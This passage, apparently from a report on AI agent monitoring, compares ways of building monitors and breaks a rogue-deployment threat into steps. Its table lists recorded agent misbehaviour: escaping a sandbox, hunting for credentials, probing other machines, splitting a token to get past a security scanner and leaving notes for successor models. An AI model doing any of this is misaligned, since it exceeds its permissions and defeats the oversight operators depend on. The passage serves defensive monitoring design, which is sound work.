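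A fair comparison could settle part of the disagreement. *VIGIL* doesn't provide one, because every monitor it tested had the same written rules and none was built from incidents. A company could choose a past date and have separate teams build one monitor from its archive up to then, one from a list of threats, and one from its written policies. All the teams would use the same language model, and each monitor would be allowed the same number of flags. The company would then test the monitors on later violations, including some that people found by reading random sessions. It would also need staged versions of severe threats, because real ones are too rare. It should report the results on staged threats separately, since the team that worked from threats may have anticipated the same situations.

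### How to combine them

METR already combines incidents with threats in its assessment of rogue deployments. A progress report by METR (2026) uses its graded incidents as evidence of motive, meaning whether agents would attempt harmful actions. Incidents are good evidence of this because they show what agents have chosen to do. They are weaker evidence of opportunity, which depends on the company's current safeguards and is easier to study by trying to get past them.

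Another method is to define levels of danger in advance and place each incident on the scale. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) uses a schema for loss of control over AI to place three incidents from the summer of 2026, involving OpenAI and Anthropic models, at Level 2. A company could decide beforehand what each level would require, such as new monitoring or a pause, so that it doesn't have to set its standards during a crisis.

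A builder can also divide a threat into steps and look for each one in the archive. The table shows this for a rogue deployment.

| What agents might need to do | Similar behavior on record |
|---|---|
| Get out of a sandbox | OpenAI's long-running model did this to post its results |
| Obtain credentials | An agent searched configuration files for other credentials after a login error |
| Reach other machines | OpenAI's long-running model explored machines without a good reason |
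| Avoid a security check | An agent split up an authentication token to get past a scanner |
| Pass instructions to later models | An OpenAI agent reportedly left notes for future versions |
| Keep running without anyone noticing | If agents succeeded, no archive would contain the case |

The builder can use recorded cases to write and test checks for most of these steps. The last step needs a staged test, in which someone secretly runs an unauthorized agent and sees whether the company finds it. Written rules also help here. If a company requires every agent to have a registered owner, a simple program can compare the running agents with the register.

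Past incidents are a sensible way to set priorities among threats of similar severity. If agents have often searched for credentials but have never tried to alter a successor's training data, a check for credential searches will probably be useful sooner. But a company that assigned reviewers only by past incident counts would give no time to threats that have never occurred. It could instead reserve a fixed share of its reviews, such as 50 of the 200 daily flags, for the most severe threats, whether or not they have occurred before.
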